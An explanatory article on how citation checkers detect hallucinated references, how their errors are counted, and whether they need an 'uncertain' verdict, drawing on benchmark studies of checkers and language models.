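# Real, uncertain or hallucinated: why tools that check machine-generated content need a third verdict, and how to measure it

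## How citation checkers work and how their mistakes are counted

A citation checker is a program that takes a reference from a paper, report or legal filing, searches for the cited work, and returns a verdict on whether the reference is genuine. Publishers and conference organisers have a new use for these programs because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. Citations are among the easier kinds of machine-generated content to check, because a reference is short and structured, and large public databases list most of the works it could point to.

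Most checkers label each reference "real" or "hallucinated", but for some references the evidence available to the checker doesn't support either verdict. Whether a checker needs a third verdict for these references depends on how it decides and how people count its mistakes.

### What a hallucinated citation is

A hallucinated citation is a reference whose work does not exist or whose details are fabricated. Here is an example, invented for the purpose:

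> L. Okafor and M. Lindqvist (2021). Night-shift length and dispensing errors in rural pharmacies. *Journal of Clinical Dispensing*, 14(2), 88–97.

The reference has plausible authors and a plausible topic, as well as a volume, an issue and a page range, but neither the article nor the journal exists. A language model can write a reference like this because it has learned the patterns that references follow, and it can follow them even when no real work matches the result.

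Published cases can be messier. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examine two references from a 2025 computing education paper. One has a title that matches nothing in the literature and a starting page on which no article in the named proceedings begins. The other has a real title but gives the wrong year and names three people who did not write the paper. Researchers disagree about how much false detail makes a reference to a real work hallucinated, so the counts that follow do not all measure quite the same thing.

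The word "fabricated" describes a reference regardless of where it came from. A fabricated reference can also come from a paper mill (a business that sells fake research papers), deliberate misconduct, or an author who copied a bad entry from a reference manager.

### How common they are

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) scanned about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, which they define as one whose title matches no existing publication. The figure rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the whole period they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision, the share of flagged references that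 were actually fabricated, at 91%. The test did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a different route and classified no individual reference. They measured the share of references that matched no known work, treated the share from before the spread of language models as the ordinary error rate, and read the later excess as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

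| Collection | Main fields | Estimated share of references hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | biomedicine | 0.27% |

Assuming that the trend held to the end of the year, they arrived at 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections for 2025.

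The two studies are often cited together, but their numbers are far apart. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz and colleagues counted in the same archive's open-access papers over three years. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index assigns to each article it lists. An invented article has no such number, so it could enter the audit only under another article's. The excluded references, mostly websites, books and reports, made up 23% of the total and may have included many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise it.

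Counts confirmed by hand are smaller but more reliable. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conference series. They confirmed at least one hallucinated citation in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, and regard both figures as lower bounds.

Newer models invent far fewer references. A 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated that test with its original prompts on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. They reported in November 2026 that fabricated citations had become rare, though some models still produce them. Fake citations already in the literature will take longer to disappear. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations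 they tracked in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

### From reference to verdict

Most citation checkers parse the reference, search for the work, compare what they retrieve with what the author wrote, and label the result. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes all four steps for a checker named CiteTracer.

Parsing means splitting the reference into fields: title, authors, venue, year, and identifiers such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers attach to an article. This is hard to do with reference lists in PDF files. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a program that many researchers use for parsing, often lost entries when a list ran over a page break. It recovered only about ten references from some papers that had 50. A lost reference gets no verdict, and a garbled one may get the wrong verdict. For example, if the parser runs an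 author's name into the title, the checker searches for a title that no database holds, even if the work is real. To reduce such errors, CiteTracer uses a second model to compare the extracted text with an image of the entry and repair what it can.

CiteTracer starts with the sources that take the fewest resources to search. It first checks a cache of references that it has already verified, then follows any link printed in the reference, then queries several bibliographic databases in parallel, and finally searches the open web. It stops at the first source that supports the verdict "real". A fabricated reference therefore goes through every stage without a match, and so does a real work that none of the sources lists.

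A search can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with hallucination. Zhao and colleagues' first pass left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing entries that did not cite academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and better title extraction reduced it to 1.54%. These two steps eliminated roughly two-thirds of the initial failures without the use of another database. Some of the remaining references were also real, since unmatched references already occurred before language models came into wide use.

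A search can also return false evidence that a work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. If several papers repeat the same invented reference, a checker that accepts a Google Scholar entry alone as proof will pass it as real.

At the comparison stage, CiteTracer's rules give each field one of three statuses. A field is a MATCH if the two values agree after the program standardizes capitalization, punctuation and known abbreviations. It is MISSING if either value is empty, and a MISMATCH otherwise. The distinction between the last two matters because a different year in the database contradicts the reference, while the absence of a year there is not evidence either way.

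Simpler checkers compare titles alone. Sakai and colleagues scored the similarity of two titles as

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title),

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other. They set aside for manual checking every citation whose best score fell below 0.9. Under that rule a 60-character title survives six typing errors. But if the author left off a 20-character subtitle that the database includes, the score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, and a real work lands on the list of suspects. This coarse screen, which picks up parsing errors as well, singled out 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a hallucinated citation in 295 of them, one in ten.

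Even a clear mismatch can come from an error in the database. Denny and colleagues checked by hand 828 references whose author lists seemed to disagree with the records of the ACM, a large computing publisher. In 229 cases, the printed paper listed the authors correctly and the error was in the ACM's stored copy of the reference.

The last stage uses these results to assign a label. When every field matches a record, "real" is the obvious choice. When a reliable record contradicts the title or authors, the checker has evidence for "hallucinated". Often it finds neither a full match nor a contradiction, because the parser damaged the entry, the databases do not cover the work, or the record lacks the field being checked.

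### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To measure a checker, somebody first has to establish the truth about a batch of references by hand, and then set each verdict against it. Suppose that a batch contains 100 references, of which 10 are hallucinated and 90 are real, and that the checker flags 20 as hallucinated. The results could look like this:

| | Verdict "hallucinated" | Verdict "real" | Total |
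|---|---|---|---|
| **In truth hallucinated** | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| **In truth real** | 12 false positives | 78 true negatives | 90 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A result is positive when the checker flags a reference as hallucinated, and negative when it passes the reference as real. A true positive is a hallucinated reference that it flagged, and a false positive is a real one that it flagged by mistake. A true negative is a real reference that it passed, and a false negative is a hallucinated one that it passed by mistake.

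Precision is the share of flagged references that are hallucinated, here 8 / 20, or 40%. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate or the detection rate, is the share of hallucinated references that the checker flagged, here 8 / 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real references that the checker flagged by mistake, here 12 / 90, or about 13%. The same 12 mistakes affect both precision and the false positive rate, but the two figures can give very different impressions of the checker. An author with a clean reference list cares about the 13%, while an editor working through the flags will notice that 12 of the 20 are wrong.

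F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 53%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so it is hard to inflate. A program that flagged all 100 references would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 18%.

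Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 86% for this batch. A program that answered "real" every time would score 90% without catching any hallucinated citations.

Actual checkers can do worse than the invented one. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of them problematic and 71 sound. Their counts work out to these rates:

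| Checker | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 47% | 97% | 51% | 63% |
| CheckIfExist | 48% | 94% | 48% | 63% |
| Hallucinator | 51% | 88% | 39% | 64% |
| HalRef | 31% | 73% | 75% | 44% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 47% | 55% | 28% | 51% |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. For four of the five checkers, about half of the flags were false alarms, although their recall ranged from 55% to 97%. The test is small, and 26 of the problematic references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. Nearly a third of the references were problematic, a far higher share than in ordinary papers, where the same checkers would raise many more false alarms for each hallucination they caught.

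Badalova and Mayr attribute the checkers' weaknesses to faulty extraction, thin database coverage and incomplete metadata, the same points at which evidence can be lost before a verdict. Their test set also has only two categories, and it counts references that are merely unverifiable as problematic.

Suppose that 9 of the 12 false positives in the invented batch are real works that no database lists, such as papers from a small regional conference in the 1980s. For each one, the checker found no record that matches the reference and none that contradicts it. It would also have found neither for Okafor and Lindqvist's article on rural pharmacies. The table has only two columns, "hallucinated" and "real", so every reference has to go into one of them, even when the checker has found neither a match nor a contradiction.

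## What an "uncertain" verdict can mean

Tools that have an "uncertain" verdict use it for different things. Some checkers label a reference "uncertain" when they find no record to support it. CiteTracer's middle class includes papers it has found but whose page numbers aren't listed in any index, while other checkers use the middle class only for references they have found to be partly wrong. The same label sometimes covers searches that crashed. An editor should respond differently to each of these cases, so a total that combines them is hard to interpret.

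### What is true and what is known

Forensic scientists have debated in depth what an uncertain verdict means. An examiner who compares a fingermark from a crime scene with a suspect's print can usually give one of three answers: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. In tests of examiners, the organisers know whether the two prints came from the same source. In 2020 Dror and Scurich proposed a third label for the test pairs themselves. A panel of experts, or a majority of the participants, would decide which pairs held too little information for a conclusion, and "inconclusive" would be the only correct answer for those pairs.

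Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, reject the proposal. They argue that two prints either come from the same source or they don't, and that "inconclusive" describes an examiner's response, not the prints. Being unsure how to get to London doesn't make London's existence uncertain, they say, and an imperfect pregnancy test doesn't create a condition between pregnant and not pregnant. They also repeat other critics' objection that, under the proposal, an examiner who correctly identified a match would count as wrong if most colleagues thought the pair inconclusive.

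The same separation applies to references: "real" and "hallucinated" describe the reference, while "uncertain" describes what a checker has found out about it. Okafor and Lindqvist's article on rural pharmacies was hallucinated whether or not anyone searched for it. A paper from a small regional conference is real even if no database lists it.

Some references are disputed because people disagree about how much false detail makes a reference hallucinated. Further searching won't settle that disagreement, so "uncertain" is a poor name for these references.

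Biedermann and Kotsoglou's argument rules out "uncertain" as a third kind of reference, but it still allows sorting references by the evidence about them, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a fact about the works. Some citation checkers use "uncertain" only as a response, while others also use it as a category in their test data.

### When the checker does not know

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses UNCERTAIN only as a verdict that a tool may return. Its benchmark is a collection of 2,526 test references, each labelled valid or hallucinated. The valid ones come mainly from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The researchers made most of the hallucinated ones by altering real entries, for example by giving a paper another paper's author list, so they know the right label for these without consulting a database. A tool that returns UNCERTAIN is therefore abstaining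 on an entry that has a correct label.

Their own checker, bibtex-updater, abstains when it cannot back an entry with a record, which happens for about 14% of entries in the main test. In a second experiment, they passed its uncertain entries to a language model that could run up to five database lookups per entry. The model returned a verdict on roughly half of them. The references had not changed, so the first tool's limits caused at least that half of the uncertainty.

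Kim and colleagues also recommend UNCERTAIN, or a human reviewer, when a work is missing from only one database. CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv cover different sets of works, and a real paper is often absent from one of them. Kim and colleagues would flag a reference only when every source lacks the work or when a record conflicts with the reference. Under this rule, enough failed searches count as evidence of hallucination. The definition of abstention doesn't settle how many are enough, which depends on how many false accusations one is willing to accept.

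### When the records do not settle it

CiteTracer sorts references into REAL, POTENTIAL and HALLUCINATED. Here the third class is a label in the test data as well as a verdict. Li and colleagues divide the three classes into 12 codes:

| Class | Code | Condition of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | R1 | Every field matches the record exactly |
| | R2 | Only the form differs, such as an abbreviated venue or an author's initials |
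| | R3 | "Et al." replaces part of a long author list |
| POTENTIAL | P1 | An author's name appears in a variant form, such as a nickname or another transliteration |
| | P2 | The source is non-academic, such as a blog post, forum thread or GitHub repository |
| | P3 | The work is real, but no source consulted records the volume, pages, publisher or location given |
| HALLUCINATED | H1 | Wrong or invented title |
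| | H2 | Wrong author list, with someone added, dropped, replaced or moved |
| | H3 | Wrong venue |
| | H4 | Wrong year |
| | H5 | An identifier that leads nowhere or to a different work |
| | H6 | A record contradicts the volume, pages, publisher or location |

The difference between P3 and H6 shows that the same error can be classed differently depending on the evidence. Suppose an author cites a real paper correctly except for its page range, 211–226, which a language model invented. If a database gives the pages as 305–320, the code is H6. If every database lists the paper without page numbers, the code is P3.

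The benchmark contains 180 P3 entries. To make them, Li and colleagues had a language model invent a volume, page range, publisher or location for a real paper, and kept the entry only if they could neither confirm nor contradict the detail from the sources they consulted. A checker restricted to those sources cannot justify a firmer verdict, so "uncertain" is the right answer on all 180, even though every one contains an invented detail.

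There is a compact notation for this in Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference material and c a claim. Then there are three possibilities:

- R ⊨ c: the material supports the claim.
- R ⊨ ¬c: the material contradicts the claim.
- Neither holds, and the claim is undetermined, the term that Belikova and Rykov (2026) use in *Mycelium*.

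For a citation checker, R is the set of records it has retrieved, and c might be the claim "this paper starts on page 211". CiteTracer's field statuses MATCH, MISMATCH and MISSING roughly correspond to the three possibilities. A lack of support, written R ⊭ c, is a weaker finding than a contradiction because it also covers claims that R neither supports nor contradicts.

Treating unsupported claims as false produces wrong labels. Valjakka and colleagues studied language models' answers to questions for which a dataset supplies short reference answers. Under one rule, an answer is hallucinated if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under another, it is hallucinated only if the reference contradicts a claim or a specific claim is false. If an answer gives the right name and adds a true date that the reference omits, it is a hallucination only under the first rule. In most pairings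 of a judging model with an answering model, the judge agreed better with human labels on 900 answers when its instructions stated the second rule.

Applying the second rule takes more than R, however, because someone has to know whether the claim is true. The human annotators could consult outside sources when the reference answers did not settle it. A librarian with the printed volume could apply this rule to the invented page range, but a checker limited to databases without page numbers could not. Belikova and Rykov also note that a claim can agree with the supplied source and still be false. Google Scholar's entries for invented works are an example.

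### "Kate", a GitHub page and a missing record

P1 and P2 have less to do with missing records. If a reference names "Kate" and the database has "Katherine", the checker has found the record but lacks a reliable rule for telling a nickname from a different person. CiteTracer's instructions allow P1 only when the surnames match one to one and in the same order. An extra author, a missing author or a changed order leads to H2.

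Li and colleagues checked by hand that the name in each of the benchmark's 91 P1 entries was a recognised variant, so these references cite real works and name the right people. A checker that knows "Kate" is short for "Katherine" and answers "real" is right, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error, which is the same problem the fingerprint critics raised.

A person could often resolve a P1 case by looking at the author's home page, so P1 is closer to an abstention than to an unsettled case. A POTENTIAL verdict also does not guarantee that the reference is sound. Of 957 references that conference organisers had confirmed as fabricated, CiteTracer put 28 in POTENTIAL, at least 17 because of ambiguous author names.

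CiteTracer assigns the code P2 directly to clearly non-academic sources, such as GitHub pages, because their citations vary too much for a uniform check against bibliographic indexes. A GitHub page gets P2 whether it is still online, has been deleted or never existed, so "outside this tool's scope" would be a plainer name for the code. An editor can often settle such a case by following the link.

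POTENTIAL also excludes ordinary academic references for which the search finds nothing, although this is the case that seems to need a third verdict most. P3 applies only when the title, authors, venue and year match a known work, and CiteTracer sends references for which it finds no evidence to the component that judges hallucinations. A real paper from a regional conference that no source lists would therefore probably be labeled HALLUCINATED, just like Okafor and Lindqvist's article. CiteTracer searches eight academic sources and the open web first, so finding nothing is stronger evidence of hallucination than a miss in one database. But Li and colleagues define hallucinated references as containing errors that a checker can verify against external sources, and finding nothing does not verify an error.

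### When the reference is partly wrong

CiteCheck, a checker that Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) present in *CITECHECK*, also has three classes, but its middle class has nothing to do with uncertainty. The program looks for the publication closest to the reference, and a language model scores their agreement, s, from 0 to 10. Two cut-offs, τ_M and τ_E, turn the score into a label:

- EXACT if s ≥ τ_E
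- MINOR if τ_M ≤ s < τ_E
- MAJOR if s < τ_M

The scale measures how much is wrong with a reference. A MINOR reference points to a real paper but has, say, the wrong year or a corrupted DOI. The error is established, and the author can correct the entry. CiteTracer would label the reference with the wrong year HALLUCINATED (code H4), so the two checkers can agree on every fact about a reference and still label it differently. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) uses the classes valid, partially valid and hallucinated, and the name of the middle class suggests that it, too, marks a degree of error.

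CiteCheck has no label for an unsettled case. MAJOR covers references whose closest match is too different, and also those for which the search finds no sufficiently similar publication. The language model reports its confidence along with the score, but the cut-offs apply to the score alone. Going by the published rules, the two checkers would treat four difficult references like this:

| Reference | In truth | CiteTracer | CiteCheck |
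|---|---|---|---|
| "Kate" for "Katherine", otherwise correct | Real work, right author | POTENTIAL (P1) | EXACT or MINOR, depending on the score |
| GitHub page | Real or invented | POTENTIAL (P2) | Depends on whether the search finds the page |
| Real paper with an invented page range that no index records | Real work, false detail | POTENTIAL (P3) | Probably EXACT, because page numbers are not among the main fields it extracts |
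| Real conference paper that no source lists | Real work | Probably HALLUCINATED | MAJOR |

The main benchmarks for these tools would not reveal the problem in the last row. Kim and colleagues kept a valid entry only if at least two databases listed its title. CiteTracer's exact matches had to appear in at least one public source, and Khajavi and colleagues started from 982 physics references that all led to retrievable works. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker handles real works that are hard to find.

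A checker can label partial error and uncertainty separately. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) does this for a different task, checking whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Its four labels are supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. If a source reports that exercise cut the risk of heart disease by up to 50% in some studies, a sentence saying that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction is partially supported rather than uncertain, because the checker can identify the error by comparing the sentence with the source.

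The boundaries are less clear elsewhere in the scheme, and a fourth label does not help much if people cannot tell when to use it. "Unsupported" includes both claims that the source never mentions and claims that it contradicts. Haan's example of an uncertain case is the claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, checked against a source that says its effectiveness varies. That source seems to contradict the word "all", so "unsupported" would fit better.

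### When a search fails or an answer declines

An uncertain verdict can also mean that the software failed. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 180 of 831 requests to the model DeepSeek-R1 ended in a service error, and the evaluation program stored each one as UNCERTAIN. Although the summary file recorded complete coverage, the model had answered only 651 entries, or 78%. In another test, of 448 entries, errors removed 151, including all 148 hallucinated ones, so the detection rate could not be calculated. The researchers report both problems. The model had not judged any of these references doubtful, and running the requests again might have produced ordinary verdicts.

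Failures inside a search are harder to notice. Li and colleagues warn that heavy use can trigger limits on database queries and reduce the evidence that CiteTracer collects. If the only database with a paper's page numbers fails to respond, a contradiction, which should lead to H6, can look like missing information, which leads to P3. To prevent this, a checker must record "the database did not respond" separately from "the database has no such record".

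Sometimes the uncertainty is in the answer being checked. A chatbot asked for a source may reply that it does not know of one. A checker can conclude with high confidence that this reply contains no hallucinated citation, so the checker itself has not abstained. Benchmarks for hallucination detection differ in how they treat such replies. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels answers as correct, hallucination or abstention and leaves the abstentions out of the scoring. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer that openly abstains as truthful. Four people worked on both papers, so even closely related projects can follow different conventions.

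The hallucination rate depends on how we count abstentions. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 hallucinated ones and 20 replies of "I don't know". If we exclude the abstentions, 20 of 80 answers are hallucinated, or 25%. If we count them as truthful, the rate is 20 of 100, or 20%. Neither figure measures how often the checker returned an "uncertain" verdict.

### The "undecided" class for machine-written text

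CiteTracer's P3 follows from a rule that a program can apply, whereas an earlier experiment with a third class relied on human impressions. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the label "undecided" for texts that either a person or a language model could have written. They collected 200 texts, 100 by people and 50 each by ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Three computer science undergraduates, all co-authors of the paper, sorted the texts into human, machine and undecided.

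At first the three annotators hardly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.14. The whole team then discussed the disputed texts without telling the annotators where they came from, and the annotators revised their labels. Kappa rose to 0.94. Texts on which they still disagreed became "undecided". The final labels compared with the true origins as follows:

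| Final label | Texts | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Human | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Undecided | 94 | 79 | 15 |

The annotators were right every time they committed to an answer, but they did so for only 21 of the 100 machine-written texts. The second kappa shows that they could reach agreement by talking, but the first suggests that three new annotators, working alone, would not apply the "undecided" class in the same way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators struggled to separate this class from the other two, and call for more precise criteria.

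All 94 undecided texts had a known author or model, so "undecided" meant that the three annotators could not tell whether a person or a machine wrote them. Reading the label as an even chance would have been badly misleading, because 84% of the undecided texts were machine-written, compared with half of all the texts. The study's three detectors tended to classify the undecided texts as machine-written, which was usually correct. The texts apparently contained clues that the software could use and the annotators could not.

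### When an index grows

Suppose a database adds page numbers for the paper whose reference gives the invented range 211–226. The reference then moves from P3 to H6, although its text has not changed. One might object that a class whose members can change in this way is not a sound basis for a verdict.

P3 describes the relation between the reference and a set of records (R in Valjakka and colleagues' notation), not the reference alone, so the change is not a serious fault. "The records available on 1 March did not settle the page range" remains true after the database grows, but the new records form a different R and can justify a different verdict. An uncertain verdict should therefore come with a date and a list of the sources searched. CiteTracer already returns the sources that support each decision, but for a P3 verdict an editor also needs to know which sources provided no useful evidence.

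A checker with only two verdicts has the same problem. If it returns "hallucinated" whenever a search finds nothing, a new database record can later change that verdict to "real". By then the author has been accused because of a gap in an index, which does more harm than a change from "uncertain" to "real".

The objection is stronger against benchmarks with fixed labels. The 180 P3 entries are correct only according to what the sources consulted by Li and colleagues contained at the time. Checking several sources means that no label depends on a single one, but the sources can still change. A later checker that finds the true page numbers and reports an error would be marked wrong despite having better evidence. The benchmark's maintainers could store the original records and make every checker use them, or verify the P3 labels again before each round of testing.

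HALLMARK's labels describe the references themselves, so they do not expire in this way. They can still be wrong, and an audit of one part of the collection found 27 real references labelled as hallucinated. The corrected labels had been wrong from the start, whereas a P3 label can be right when assigned and out of date a year later.

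## What two-way checkers do with cases they cannot settle

When a checker that can answer only "real" or "hallucinated" cannot settle a reference, it has to call the reference hallucinated, call it real, or leave it out of the results. Designers don't always state which policy they chose. Some may not have chosen one deliberately, because the policy can follow from a detail such as what the program does when a database fails to respond.

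Take the invented batch of 100 references again, 10 of them hallucinated. The checker flagged 20, eight of them correctly, and nine of its 12 false positives were real works that no database lists. Suppose that for five of the eight hallucinated references it caught, the search had also found nothing either way. That makes 14 unsettled references, nine real and five hallucinated, and the checker's error rates depend on what it does with them:

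| Policy for the 14 unsettled references | References flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call them hallucinated | 20 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 90 (13%) |
| Call them real | 6 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| Leave them out | 6 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 81 (4%) |

The searches are identical in all three rows. The checker catches the same three hallucinated references whether the 14 references are left out or called real, but leaving them out seems to double the detection rate.

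### A missing record counts as "Fake"

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, present a checker that follows the first policy. For a citation with title T, authors A, link or identifier U, venue V and year Y, they define

S = C(T) × C(A) × C(U) × C(V) × C(Y),

where C is 1 if the field is consistent with the retrieved record and 0 otherwise. The verdict is "Fake" if no record of the work exists or if S = 0. Since S is a product, one inconsistent field is enough.

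"Consistent" allows some differences. The title of an academic work must match word for word, apart from capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. Authors may appear as initials, in a different order or shortened to "et al.", and the year may differ by up to two if a preprint was later published in a journal or at a conference.

The formula has no value for a field that the record lacks. Taken literally, it gives C(V) = 0 for a record without a venue, and therefore "Fake". However, the instructions to the language model that makes the decision require a match on title and authors and allow reasonable variation in the rest, so a missing venue would probably pass.

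CiteAudit allows for inconclusive results partway through its checks. It first looks in a store of references it has already verified, then searches the web, and checks any mismatch or inconclusive result against scholarly sources such as publisher pages and Google Scholar. It labels a reference that fails there "Fake". The model must answer "match" or "no match", so it answers "no match" both when the search returned a record with different authors and when it returned nothing useful. It also writes a short note giving its reason, which might let an editor tell the two cases apart.

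On references from real manuscripts, CiteAudit caught 444 of 467 fake ones and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real ones, or 5%. A thorough search evidently finds a record for nearly all real works. But the test favours the policy, because the annotators also labelled a citation hallucinated when they found no matching record. If neither they nor the checker could find a real work, the wrong verdict would count as a correct detection. The benchmark also excluded citations on which the annotators could not agree after an exhaustive search, which is the third policy applied to the test data.

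### Trusting the author

Researchers who check references by hand, by contrast, often give the citation the benefit of the doubt. Sakai and colleagues say their manual check "basically trusts the papers" and accepts more misses in return for fewer false accusations. If they found a similar paper, they called the citation hallucinated only if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. They still called a citation hallucinated if they found no corresponding paper.

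Denny and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if a search failed to find it and it contained details that were verifiably fabricated. If nobody can find a real paper from a small regional conference online, it would therefore count as hallucinated under Sakai and colleagues' rule and under CiteAudit's, but not under Denny and colleagues'. However, their rule lets an invented reference pass if nobody can prove any of its details false.

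A single study can mix policies. In HALLMARK's main results, Kim and colleagues leave out a reference when a language model answers UNCERTAIN, but count it as valid when their own checker, bibtex-updater, abstains. They disclose this and report each tool's coverage beside its scores.

### The same lookups under three rules

Databases often disagree about whether a work exists, and a two-way checker needs a rule for that as well. Kim and colleagues looked up 1,119 references from HALLMARK, 513 real and 606 hallucinated, in CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv. A database confirmed a reference if it returned a record with a title at least 85% similar. They then applied three rules to the same lookups (the counts here follow from their rates):

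| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate | Hallucinated references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database misses | 0.835 | 0.729 | about 506 | about 374 |
| Flag if fewer than half confirm | 0.417 | 0.201 | about 253 | about 103 |
| Flag only if all three miss | 0.251 | 0.049 | about 152 | about 25 |

Moving from the first rule to the last spares about 350 real references and lets through about 350 more hallucinated ones.

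The first rule has a high detection rate mainly because it flags most references, whether real or hallucinated. It leaves a real paper unflagged only if all three databases list it, but arXiv has only what authors post there, and fewer than half of HALLMARK's valid entries have a DOI, the identifier CrossRef is built on.

Many of the first rule's correct flags were probably luck. The matching program compared only titles, so it could not detect when a real paper had been given another paper's authors. The rule flags such a reference if arXiv does not have the paper, but it would flag the correct reference too. Requiring no match in any of the three databases removes most of these lucky flags and lowers the detection rate to 25%.

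A checker can recover the lost detections by comparing the other fields and flagging contradictions. bibtex-updater does this, with a detection rate of 0.820 and a false positive rate of 0.051. Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its scores as an upper bound. They caution that the title comparison only approximates how a language model would judge the lookups. The order of the three rules should carry over to other checkers, but the exact rates may not.

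Language models seem to move towards the first rule when they have search tools. In tests from May 2026, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references when it worked from memory and 47.8% when it could run up to five database lookups, while its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it used bibtex-updater. The instructions for the runs with tools allowed only VALID or HALLUCINATED as a final answer. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match.

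GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater flagged a much smaller share of real references when the databases covered the works well. In a set of citations that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews, it flagged 4.5% of the real references it judged, compared with 47.0% in the main test. The real references in that set were all journal articles that the databases list, so the model seldom had to decide what a missing record meant.

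### When the database does not answer

While Kim and colleagues were running their tests, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key. OpenAlex had started to require a key early in 2026, and their program relied on access without one. If a checker treats either failure as "no record found", an author can face an accusation because the checker could not access a database.

The same kind of failure can make a checker pass everything. Kim and colleagues tried to test HaRC, which searches Google Scholar, but Google Scholar blocked it. HaRC could not finish a single reference in 150 seconds with one setting, and exited normally without printing a verdict with another. It checked none of the 1,119 references, yet a saved results file lists a detection rate of 20.9% and a false positive rate of 4.5%. All the flags came from separate preliminary tests for problems such as impossible years and authors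 called "John Doe", and the remaining references in effect counted as real. Anyone who saw only the file might conclude that HaRC was a cautious checker. Kim and colleagues left HaRC out of their comparison.

Those preliminary tests handle failures better. They flag a DOI only if the official DOI service reports that the DOI does not exist. After a network error or a refused request, they give no verdict and pass the reference to the main checker.

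### When the paper is newer than the model

A language model that checks references from memory has a coverage gap of its own, because it has seen nothing published after its training data end. Kim and colleagues measured the effect with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. Some of the false positive rates, all from May 2026, were:

| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
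| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024. Its detection rate on the newer references also rose, from 83.7% to 95.8%, but only because it flagged most unfamiliar references.

The prompt in this test let the models answer UNCERTAIN, so a missing third verdict was not the cause. GPT-5.1 had hardly used the option in the main test either. Kim and colleagues then reminded the models that their knowledge has a cutoff, and told them to answer UNCERTAIN if they could not confidently recall a paper. GPT-5.1's false positive rate fell to zero on the newer references it still judged, but it also declined to judge 52.7% of the older ones, many of which it could presumably have recognised. A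 third verdict is therefore of limited use when a model cannot tell which papers it doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the option more selectively, on 48.9% of the newer references and 8.7% of the older ones.

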